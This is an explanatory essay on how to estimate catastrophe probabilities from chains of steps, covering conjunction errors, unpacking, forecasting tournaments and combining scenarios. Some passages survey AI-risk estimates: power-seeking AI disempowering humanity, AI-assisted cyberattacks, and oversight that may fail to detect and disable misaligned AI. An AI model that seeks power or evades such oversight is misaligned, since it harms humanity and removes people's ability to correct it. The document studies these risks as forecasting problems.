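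In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that dividing a claim into stages can mislead, but thought that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix with fewer premises, and with three premises he again got about 5%. Merging steps should not change the total, so a big change would have been a sign that the estimate depended on how he had divided the claim.

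*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a different objection: the report focuses on how people might fail to avoid catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer suspects that this choice lowers everyone's estimates of the risk. Readers can test this by writing the opposite chain, a list of what must go right for the world to become safe. Someone who gives catastrophe 5% and safety 30% by the same deadline is giving 65% to a world that is neither ruined nor secure. If they don't believe that, at least one of the chains is wrong.

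It also helps to estimate the probability of the whole scenario directly and compare the results. In a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, the average direct estimate of an AI catastrophe was 23.2%, while the product of the averages for six steps was 18.7%. Among those who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying the steps gave a slightly lower estimate both times, as Yudkowsky would expect. The gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, since vivid stories can also push a direct estimate too high.

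The most useful check on a single step is to ask the engineer for the reasoning behind her conditional probability, because the number alone is hard to assess. An answer like "It is 50% because a storm that destroyed 40 of our transformers would probably have destroyed the neighbours' as well" shows that she has imagined the earlier steps and adjusted her estimate accordingly.

### When the step probabilities are uncertain

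The engineers' 12%, 25% and 50% look firmer than they are. Suppose each one is the midpoint between two equally plausible values, and that finding out one value would say nothing about the others:

| Step | Low value | High value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large storm | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Wide damage | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Slow replacement | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The eight combinations have products of 0.04%, 0.16%, 0.2%, 0.36%, 0.8%, 1.44%, 1.8% and 7.2%. Their mean is still 1.5%, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means when the factors are independent, but their median is only about 0.6%. Six of the eight products are below the mean, and the combination of three high values accounts for 60% of the mean.

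The two averages differ because low and high values don't cancel out in a product. The product is high only if every step has a high probability. One very low probability makes it small, and later steps can't raise it because a probability can't exceed 100%.

When there are more steps or the ranges are continuous, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value from each step's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how much the answer could change if the engineers learned more.

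The regulator asked how likely the blackout is, and the mean gives that probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the chance of a blackout is 5%. The median is the figure that the estimate from a thorough investigation would be equally likely to fall above or below. In the grid example, more research would probably lower the estimate, but has a one-in-eight chance of raising it to 7.2%.

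All this assumes the uncertainties are independent. If one unknown fact made all three probabilities high or all three low, the product would be either 0.04% or 7.2%, with a mean of 3.6%. The engineers' 25% and 50% would then be too low as step probabilities, because the occurrence of the earlier steps would be evidence that all the high values were correct.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" estimate

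A 2022 essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied this reasoning to the six-premise argument. The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to study why humanity has found no alien civilisations. The essay's survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They answered questions adapted from the six premises. The questions assumed that human-level AI had already been invented and set no deadline, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 5% by 2070.

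Multiplying the average answers gave the 18.7% already mentioned. The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew an answer for each of the six steps, possibly from different respondents, and multiplied the six answers. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The central figure was 1.6%.

That 1.6% is a geometric mean, calculated on the odds. A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so the many tiny products pull it down. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was just under 10%. Critics replied that if the 5,000 products represent different ways the world might be, anyone betting on a catastrophe should use the ordinary mean. This objection seems right, and it makes the headline figure much less surprising. The geometric mean of odds has reasonable uses, such as pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, but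 here the author applied it to combinations of answers that nobody had given.

The simulation also assumes that a respondent's answers for different steps are independent. Suppose one respondent gives each of six steps 20% and another gives each 90%. Their own totals are about 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from the two respondents, the mean falls to 2.8%, because the pessimist is rarely drawn six times in a row. Real respondents may well be consistently optimistic or pessimistic, and mixing their answers removes that pattern.

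A later test of the independence assumption multiplied each person's own six answers. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary mean from just under 10% to 17.3%. The assumption therefore mattered, though less than the choice of average. Dropping the most extreme answers for each step had a larger effect, raising the geometric mean to about 7%.

Six required steps may also be the wrong structure. Survey respondents were asked to accept it, so any bias in the chain carried over into every simulation. The chain treats containing an AI as a one-time task, but developers may build many dangerous systems and have to contain all of them.

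The general pattern still holds. Someone who is very uncertain about several steps should expect that learning more would probably lower the estimate, with a small chance of raising it a great deal. The survey also revealed a disagreement that a single overall number would have hidden. Experts and other respondents gave similar answers to most questions, but on whether a power-seeking AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, the experts averaged 75.9% and the whole group 57.0%.

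### Chains for attacks that happen every year

Cyberattacks are frequent, so analysts can estimate a yearly rate of harm instead of the chance of a single event. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. Analysts first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if AI systems reached a given score on a test of relevant skills, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines their estimates and uncertainty.

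With invented figures, 100 gangs that each attempt five attacks a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $10 million of damage per success would do

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $100 million

of damage a year. If AI let each gang attempt eight attacks and succeed 3% of the time, the figure would rise to $240 million. The increase is larger than either change would suggest alone, since more attempts and a higher success rate multiply each other.

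*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models scenarios of this kind as a Bayesian network and draws samples from it. It reports separately how much AI adds to the risk through the success rate, the volume of attacks and the choice of targets, so defenders can see where AI would help attackers most. It also compares human estimates with estimates from language models, which could make the numbers easier to update as AI improves.

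Analysts can compare the figures for attacks without AI with records of real attacks, which they cannot do for the premises about power-seeking AI. The figures for AI's contribution still rest mostly on expert judgement. An expert who overestimates what a high test score means in practice will probably overestimate both the number of attacks and their success rate. A simulation that draws the two independently will therefore produce too narrow a range of possible damage.

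## How scenarios distort judgement, and what corrects it

Nearly every number in the engineers' chain came from somebody's judgement. Writing a scenario can shift that judgement without anyone learning anything new about the grid. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that a detailed story can make people overestimate the chance of a disaster, and that people can underestimate routes to disaster that nobody wrote down or that they tried and failed to imagine.

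### How a story raises the estimate

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

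Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. Analysts are usually in the same position, since they estimate the probability of the story they are given without seeing a shorter version to compare it with.

The design also leaves open which group was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman gave 245 students a similar pair of questions about 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their typical answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their typical answer was 3.1%. The conjunction fallacy shows that these estimates are in the wrong order, but either may be the one to change. The first half may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, the story reminded the second half of a real danger, and the right correction is to raise the estimate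 for floods in general rather than lower the one for earthquake floods.

Some details mislead more than others. In another experiment, 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked how likely the police were to find out various things about him. Half the students had "killed one of his employees" on their list, and 23% of them ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. For the other half, the entry added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not otherwise have occurred to the reader. Good scenario writers look for details that meet these conditions.

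Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference, so the effect didn't depend on finding reasons. In a second experiment, with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made students more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of its win-loss record.

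Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the work in 1982 to events in people's own lives, such as committing a crime or winning a prize, and again found that imagining an event made it seem more likely. An engineer who spends a month on the March storm may therefore judge it more likely just because she can now picture it easily. This is one reason to have someone other than the scenario's author estimate its probability.

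### Unpacking an event into its cases

Listing several scenarios has an effect of its own. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory*, which starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description gathers some amount of support, written *s*, from whatever evidence comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

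s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A description that lists its component cases usually has more support than one that leaves them implicit, so people judge it more probable. This is the *unpacking effect*. Suppose an engineer's support is 1 for "a long blackout" and 9 for "no long blackout", so she gives the blackout a probability of 10%. If naming a solar storm, a cyberattack and an ice storm as possible causes raises the blackout's support to 1.5, her estimate rises to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14%, although she has learned nothing new about any of them.

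The formula also predicts when a set of probabilities will add up to more than 100%. With only two possibilities, the two judgements share a denominator, so they add up to 100%. With four, people compare each one with a vague "something else", which has less support than the other three possibilities would have in total if someone named them. If each possibility has a support of 1 and "something else" has only 2 instead of 3, people will give each possibility a probability of one third, and the total will be 133%.

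When students and professionals in experiments judged possibilities separately, their probabilities added up to too much. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites earlier work in which students forecast terrorism, either as a whole or split into attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by others. The probabilities for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the probability for the whole. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts for almost 20 years, reported in 2005 that after experts had worked through several possible futures in scenario exercises, their probabilities added up to more than one.

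In the main part of Tetlock's research, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they barely did better than a rule that gave each outcome a third. In the scenario exercises, experts gave probability to new futures without taking enough away from the old ones, so imagining several futures may be a weaker remedy for being too sure of one than it seems.

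### How missing routes and failed stories lower it

People notice the cases on a list far more than the cases missing from it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a branch for all other problems, and asked how often each branch would be to blame. When the researchers removed some of the named branches, their share of failures should have moved to "other problems". Experienced mechanics raised that category only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse.

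If the missing branches account for 40 of every 100 failures, a mechanic who makes only half the correction moves 20 of them to "other problems" and spreads the remaining 20 over the branches still on the page. Those branches then look more important than they are. *Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches, which fits the unpacking effect. In the car experiment, the missing 40 had to end up somewhere on the tree because the car had already failed. But when the engineers forget a route to a long blackout, its probability can go to "no long blackout" instead, which lowers the total.

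Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people make "all other" too small. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment pointed mainly to the first reason and, to a lesser extent, the second. The remedy is therefore to search for more causes, since warning people that the tree may be incomplete doesn't help them think of what is missing.

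Trying and failing to imagine a scenario can also lower an estimate. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, had people imagine falling ill. Imagining the illness made it seem more likely when it was easy to picture, in line with Carroll's result, but less likely when it was hard to picture. People apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

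How easily a person can picture an illness depends on what she has read and felt, which has no effect on how fast the disease spreads. The same problem affects any analyst who tries to build a scenario, gets stuck and concludes that the danger is small. She may have got stuck because her imagination is limited. If an expert on transformers can't think how hackers would keep a power grid down for two weeks, she has learned that she knows little about hacking. Someone who attacks control systems for a living might see a way in an afternoon.

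A failed scenario is better evidence when the analyst can name what stopped it than when she only ran out of ideas, because a colleague can check the obstacle she names. For example, she might report that attackers would have to destroy equipment at 60 separate sites, and that each site has manual controls they can't reach through a network. A better-informed attacker might still find a way around these obstacles.

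The ease of imagining examples also affects how people treat probabilities they are given. In the two experiments in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read that a defendant's DNA matched a sample from a murder scene. They took his claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A regulator may likewise take a one-in-a-thousand risk more seriously when an example comes to mind.

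Tversky and Kahneman pointed to a further bias that can make disasters seem too unlikely. Scenarios work well for an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, but poorly for one that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing somewhere. For example, a grid operator can describe recovery from a storm as a series of sensible steps, but a blackout could come from any of a hundred small breakdowns, none of them convincing on its own.

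### Listing the causes with their probabilities

A list of causes can raise or lower how likely people think an outcome is, depending on whether the list includes numbers. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a newly discovered infection from a flea bite. The 376 participants who remained after exclusions rated how likely infection was on a slider without numbers, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

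| What people read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea, responsible for all 58% | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea, without probabilities | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its own probability | 48 |

The middle row shows the unpacking effect. In the last row, the small numbers apparently lowered people's impression of the whole, as if people were partly averaging the probabilities instead of adding them. In another experiment, a drug caused headaches in 70% of users by acting on one protein. When Karmarkar and Kupor added a second protein that caused headaches in a further 0.001%, people rated a headache as less likely, although the true risk was slightly higher.

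These participants already knew the total, so the slider measured how likely the infection felt rather than what probability they would have calculated. The totals in the main experiments were also large, between 58% and 86%, and a regulator who reads about a 10% risk might respond differently. Still, because of this result, the engineers should not just list a chain like 12%, 25% and 50% for one route and similar small figures for the others. They should add up the routes themselves and put the total first, because readers may not do the addition even when they can see all the parts.

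### The dispute over conjunction errors

Tversky and Kahneman attributed many conjunction errors to *representativeness*. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been active in social causes as a student. More than 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". On this explanation, people judged probability by how well Linda resembled each type of person, and her description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller.

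*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) argues that the evidence no longer fits the resemblance explanation. People make the same error when they bet on unique future events, where there is no type to resemble, and when they judge the eye and hair features of aliens on imaginary planets, about which they know nothing. They also make it about as often when the two halves of the statement concern different people, as in "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz". In these experiments, the probabilities of the two halves predict the error.

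Their own explanation is that people reason correctly from a noisy memory. To judge the chance of an event, a person recalls a sample of past episodes and counts those in which it happened, but misreads each episode with some small probability *d*. If the true probability is P, the average estimate will be

(1 − 2d) × P + d.

If d is 5%, the average estimate for an event with a true probability of 1% is 5.9%, because misread non-events far outnumber misread events. For very likely events the reverse is true, so the average estimate is too low. Individual estimates also vary around their averages, so the estimate for a detailed event is sometimes higher than the estimate for the simpler event that contains it.

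Scatter alone can produce the error at most half the time, far short of 85%. Costello and Watts therefore add that people misread combined events slightly more often than simple ones, because they have two things to check instead of one. For example, a simple event might have a true probability of 2%, and a detailed version of it 1.5%. If people misread the first 5% of the time and the second 6.5% of the time, their average estimates will be 6.8% and 7.8%, and most people will wrongly judge the detailed version more likely.

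When they simulated this process for 29 combined events from an earlier study, the simulated error rates correlated with the real ones at 0.95. The program could search for a suitable true probability for each combined event separately, which makes that correlation less impressive. The simulated rates also reached only 69%, while the real ones reached 84%. A rival theory, that people average the two probabilities and give the lower one more weight, has a more obvious problem, because it predicts an error rate of at least 50% for every pair of events, and the real rate was below 10% for some pairs.

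Both sides expect causal stories to produce the most errors. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of people thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the person over 55 was someone else. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to the causal link between age and heart attacks. On the noise account, the link makes the detailed event nearly as probable as the simple one, so a little noise in people's estimates is enough to reverse their order.

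The noise account is less well supported for disasters. Costello and Watts fitted it to probabilities between roughly 8% and 90%. With a misreading rate of 5%, it predicts no average estimate below 5%, yet the typical forecaster in Istanbul gave figures well under 1%. The comparison is inexact because the forecasters' figures are geometric means, but people who estimate the chance of an invasion probably do more than count memories.

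If noise does play a large part, that is a reason to break a scenario into steps. Suppose the engineers' 12%, 25% and 50% are the true probabilities, so the whole solar-storm route has a probability of 1.5%. With d at 5%, direct estimates of the whole route would average 6.4%. Estimates of the three steps would average 15.8%, 27.5% and 50%, and their product is 2.2%, which is much closer. The advantage disappears in a long chain of likely steps, because noise lowers the estimate of each step. Ten steps at 95% have a true product of 60%, but the noisy estimates multiply to 37%, so noise would be one more cause of the multiple-stage fallacy.

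### Asking the question differently

Small changes in wording can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher percentage for the second question. When other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of what percentage lowered it to 25%, and both changes together lowered it to 11%.

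The engineers can word their own questions in the same way. They would first ask how many of 1,000 grids like this one, each watched for 20 years, would be hit by a large solar storm, and answer 120. They would then ask how many of those 120 would have widespread transformer damage, and answer 30. Finally, they would ask how many of those 30 would be without power for more than two weeks, and answer 15. Because each question asks about part of the previous group, they are unlikely to answer with a larger number than the one before.

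Counting this way puts the answers in the right order but doesn't make them accurate. An engineer who wrongly believes that large storms will hit 400 of the 1,000 grids will produce a consistent set of numbers, all of them too high.

### Training people to forecast

Testing whether training improves accuracy is harder, because researchers have to wait for the events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues did this in a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and reported the results in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the competition's first year, beginning in September 2011, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy by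 the end of the year.

The scenario course taught people to think of more possible futures and to use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100% to mutually exclusive outcomes. The probability course taught people to start from similar past cases, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors.

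Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The scores below are for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| First-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
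| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole first year, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Probability training beat no training again in the second year, when the researchers dropped the scenario course. Thinking in scenarios didn't make these forecasters worse on average, at least when they were also taught the traps of doing so. But for somebody with only 45 minutes for training, learning to look up similar past cases seems more useful. Working in a team also helped, and by the last week of a question it helped more than either course.

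We can't learn much about disasters from the tournament. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0002, and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000002. On a question like the regulator's, these two forecasters would get almost identical scores unless the blackout happened, even though one estimate is ten times the other. The advice to start from similar cases is also hardest to follow when few such cases exist.

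### The test of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain recommend a different remedy, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with one column for each explanation and one row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation, from −2 to +2. She drops evidence that doesn't help tell the explanations apart, then adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

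The last rule can produce odd results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A second explanation has almost no evidence either way, just one piece that mildly contradicts it. The method ranks the second explanation higher because it ignores the support for the first.

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. They had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. With this information they could in principle calculate the correct probabilities for the four tribes, which the researchers put at 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

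The unpacking effect was large in both groups. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% for analysts working without the method and 177% for those who used it. The average error was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it, compared with 33 for random numbers. With only 25 analysts in each group, the difference of about 4 points before rounding could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from the method reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11, which rules out a large benefit on a task of this kind.

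The method did make analysts much better at recognising which features of the captured man were informative. But this didn't lead to better probability estimates, possibly because the method gives analysts only a crude way to combine the evidence.

In real intelligence work, analysts don't get a complete list of explanations or exact percentages, so a defender of the method could say that the test left out the conditions it was designed for. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why the method should help with a harder problem when it doesn't help with an easier one. That seems right for estimating probabilities. It is less clear for the method's other purpose, stopping analysts from settling on one explanation too soon, because the participants were given all four explanations at the start.

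### Repairing the numbers afterwards

The most effective remedies in the same experiment required nothing more from the analysts. The researchers took each analyst's four probabilities and moved them by the smallest amount that would make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so each loses 5 points, giving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total is easier and worked slightly better, reducing the error to 13 points.

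The choice between the two rules matters much more for rare events. Suppose a safety engineer assigns probabilities of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% to four ways a dam could fail, and 90% to no failure, for a total of 104%. The smallest-change rule subtracts 0.8 points from every answer, which cuts the 2% to 1.2%. Dividing each answer by the total cuts it only to 1.9%. Subtraction removes a larger share of a small probability than of a large one, so it could reduce the engineer's estimate of a rare danger almost to zero.

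Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts also helped, cutting the error to 9 points, 61% less than in the original judgements. Averaging just three people's answers achieved most of this gain. But Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averages of random answers drift towards 25% for each tribe, which was never very far from the truth in this task. Better evidence of real knowledge was that larger groups of analysts came closer to ranking the four tribes correctly, while larger sets of random answers did not.

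With a rare disaster, that drift towards the middle would make the estimate too high. If people with no knowledge of the subject pick numbers between 0% and 100% for the chance of a long blackout, their average will be close to 50%, so a panel's average is useful only if its members know something about the subject.

The engineers can also estimate the *complement*, the chance that the grid gets through the next 20 years without a long blackout, and check that this and their 10% add up to 100%. People are often consistent on questions with only two answers. The analysts in the tribe experiment also estimated the probabilities that the captured man was friendly and that he was hostile, which added up to 98% in one group and 95% in the other. But in an earlier study by Mandel, analysts' probabilities for such questions added up to well under 100%, and training with tree diagrams improved them.

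The engineers' answers can be consistent and still be distorted by the unpacking effect, since 14% and 86% add up to 100% just as 10% and 90% do. Support theory suggests describing the complement in as much detail as the catastrophe. The engineers would list ways the grid might avoid a blackout: the storm misses, the spares are enough, or the neighbours lend transformers in time. In the earlier example, naming three routes to a blackout raised its support from 1 to 1.5 and the estimate to 14%. If naming the ways to avoid one raises the support for no blackout from 9 to 12, the estimate falls to 1.5 / 13.5, or about 11%.

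## Combining several scenarios into one estimate

The engineers repeat the exercise for their other two routes and get 2% for a cyberattack and 3% for an ice storm, alongside the 1.5% for a solar storm. Each figure is the chance that the route causes a long blackout in the next 20 years, whether or not another route does too. The regulator wants a single number, the chance that at least one of the three causes a long blackout in that period.

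### Limits on the total

The total for the listed routes can't be smaller than the largest single probability, because every ice-storm blackout counts towards it. It can't be larger than the sum either, because the sum already counts every blackout at least once. So

3% ≤ P(at least one of the three) ≤ 1.5% + 2% + 3% = 6.5%.

The total reaches 6.5% only if no two routes ever cause a long blackout in the same 20 years. It falls to 3% only if the routes are nested, which here means that a solar storm or a cyberattack never causes a long blackout except in a period when an ice storm causes one too. If the routes are independent, the engineers multiply the chances that each one doesn't happen and subtract the result from 1:

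1 − 0.985 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 6.4%.

This is so close to the sum because few grids would have long blackouts from more than one cause. Out of 1,000 such grids over 20 years, solar storms would cause long blackouts in 15, cyberattacks in 20 and ice storms in 30, which adds up to 65. Only one or two grids would be counted more than once, so about 64 different grids would have a long blackout.

The engineers could make the three figures add up exactly by assigning each grid's first long blackout to the event that started it, as they originally planned. Each figure would then be slightly smaller, because it would leave out grids that another route had already blacked out.

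### Causes that routes share

Independence is doubtful here, because all three routes may depend on how fast the operator can replace transformers. A *shared cause* is a fact about the world that makes several routes easier or harder at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that replacement will be slow throughout the period. If it is slow, the three routes have probabilities of 3%, 4% and 6%. (The 3% for the solar storm comes from its first two steps, 12% × 25%.) If replacement is fast, all three are zero. The averages are still 1.5%, 2% and 3%, and the total is

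0.5 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.94) = 6.2%.

The shared cause lowers the total from 6.4% to 6.2%. Raising the estimate for the ice storm from 3% to 4% would change the total much more. Dependence affects only the overlap between routes, which is small when every route is unlikely.

This stops being true if the shared cause is rare and powerful. Suppose the chance of slow replacement is only 5%, but the routes have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 60% when it happens. Their averages are the same as before, but the total drops to 4.2%, because a grid with slow replacement would often suffer more than one long blackout. Dependence also matters when the routes are likely. Three routes at 30%, 40% and 50% have a sum of 120%, which is useless as an upper limit, and the total is 79% if they are independent and 50% if they are nested.

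Sometimes the same factor makes one route to catastrophe less likely and another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives an example from AI: restricting access to the most powerful models may prevent misuse, but the danger that a few people will concentrate power is a reason to distribute AI more widely. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe under wide access and 2% under tight control, that a seizure of power has a 2% chance under wide access and 18% under tight control, and that the two policies are equally likely. Each route then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19.6%, close to the 20% sum.

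An analyst can easily overestimate the total risk by assuming, for each scenario, the conditions that favor it. If she puts misuse at 18% assuming wide access, and a seizure of power at 18% assuming tight control, adding them gives 36%. No possible world has that risk, because access can't be both wide and tightly controlled. Before adding the probabilities, she needs to check that the scenarios share the same background assumptions.

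### Finding double counting

The engineers can catch most problems by asking two questions about each pair of routes. Could one blackout fit both descriptions, as it could if attackers struck during an ice storm? And would learning that one route had happened change their estimate for the other? If so, the routes probably share a cause, which the engineers can put into the calculation as they did with slow replacement.

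Double counting also happens when a list mixes starting events with later steps. Suppose a colleague adds "transformer shortage, 4%" as a fourth route to a national blackout. The sum rises from 6.5% to 10.5%, but it shouldn't, because the shortage is already a step in the other three routes. Lists of AI risks are prone to this error. "Terrorists use AI to design a virus", "an engineered pandemic" and "a company releases a model without testing it" could all describe the same disaster.

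### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy makes an estimate too low, whereas the *reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes it too high. A forecaster overestimates each of many alternatives by a little, and the total approaches 100%. Suppose 30 independent routes each have a true probability of 0.1%, so the probability that at least one occurs is 3%. On Costello and Watts's account of noisy memory, 5% is a typical estimate for a near-impossible event, and the forecaster might defend it as cautious for any one route. If she gives every route 5%, the total is 79%.

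The engineers can guard against this by comparing the total with experience. If grids like theirs had a 79% chance of a long blackout in any 20-year period, most countries with such grids would have had one recently. The engineers can also estimate the probability of a group of similar routes before dividing it among them, so that adding another route to the group doesn't automatically raise the total. Only the second check is available for AI.

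People seldom write such sums down. More often they call the case for a conclusion "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough to make the conclusion true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism about AI, does this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). It argues that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it would have many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough.

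If that is right, the conclusion is much more likely to hold than any single argument for it. But each advantage may not be sufficient alone, and one obstacle might defeat several of them. For instance, if progress in engineering depended mostly on experiments that take months, faster thinking and better mathematics might not help much. The advantages would then be close to nested, and adding more of them to the list would barely change the estimate.

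### Counting the ways to survive

All the estimates so far have started from ways in which things go wrong. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from ways in which humanity survives. They name four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
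- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

They look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They see serious obstacles to every story. Huge amounts of money and talent are going into AI, which makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would have to hold everywhere, even though each country would gain by breaking it. AI systems are likely to compete with people for resources and control, and even small lapses in oversight add up over thousands of years.

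In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. The probability is

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × …

and so on through the fourth. Because each factor assumes that the earlier stories have failed, the calculation can't count the same survival twice. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They work out the result for five imaginary people, who give each story the following chances of success if the previous ones have failed:

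| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly calls this the ratio of their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three. It also puts the risk for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, at between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316. Neither error affects the main argument that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

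### Whether the burden of proof falls on optimists

Cappelen and colleagues think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics about AI risk, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in stories about its destruction. In their example, someone gives the two plateaus a combined chance of at most 80%. That leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the risk of destruction below 5%, she must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. They call this quite a strong attitude.

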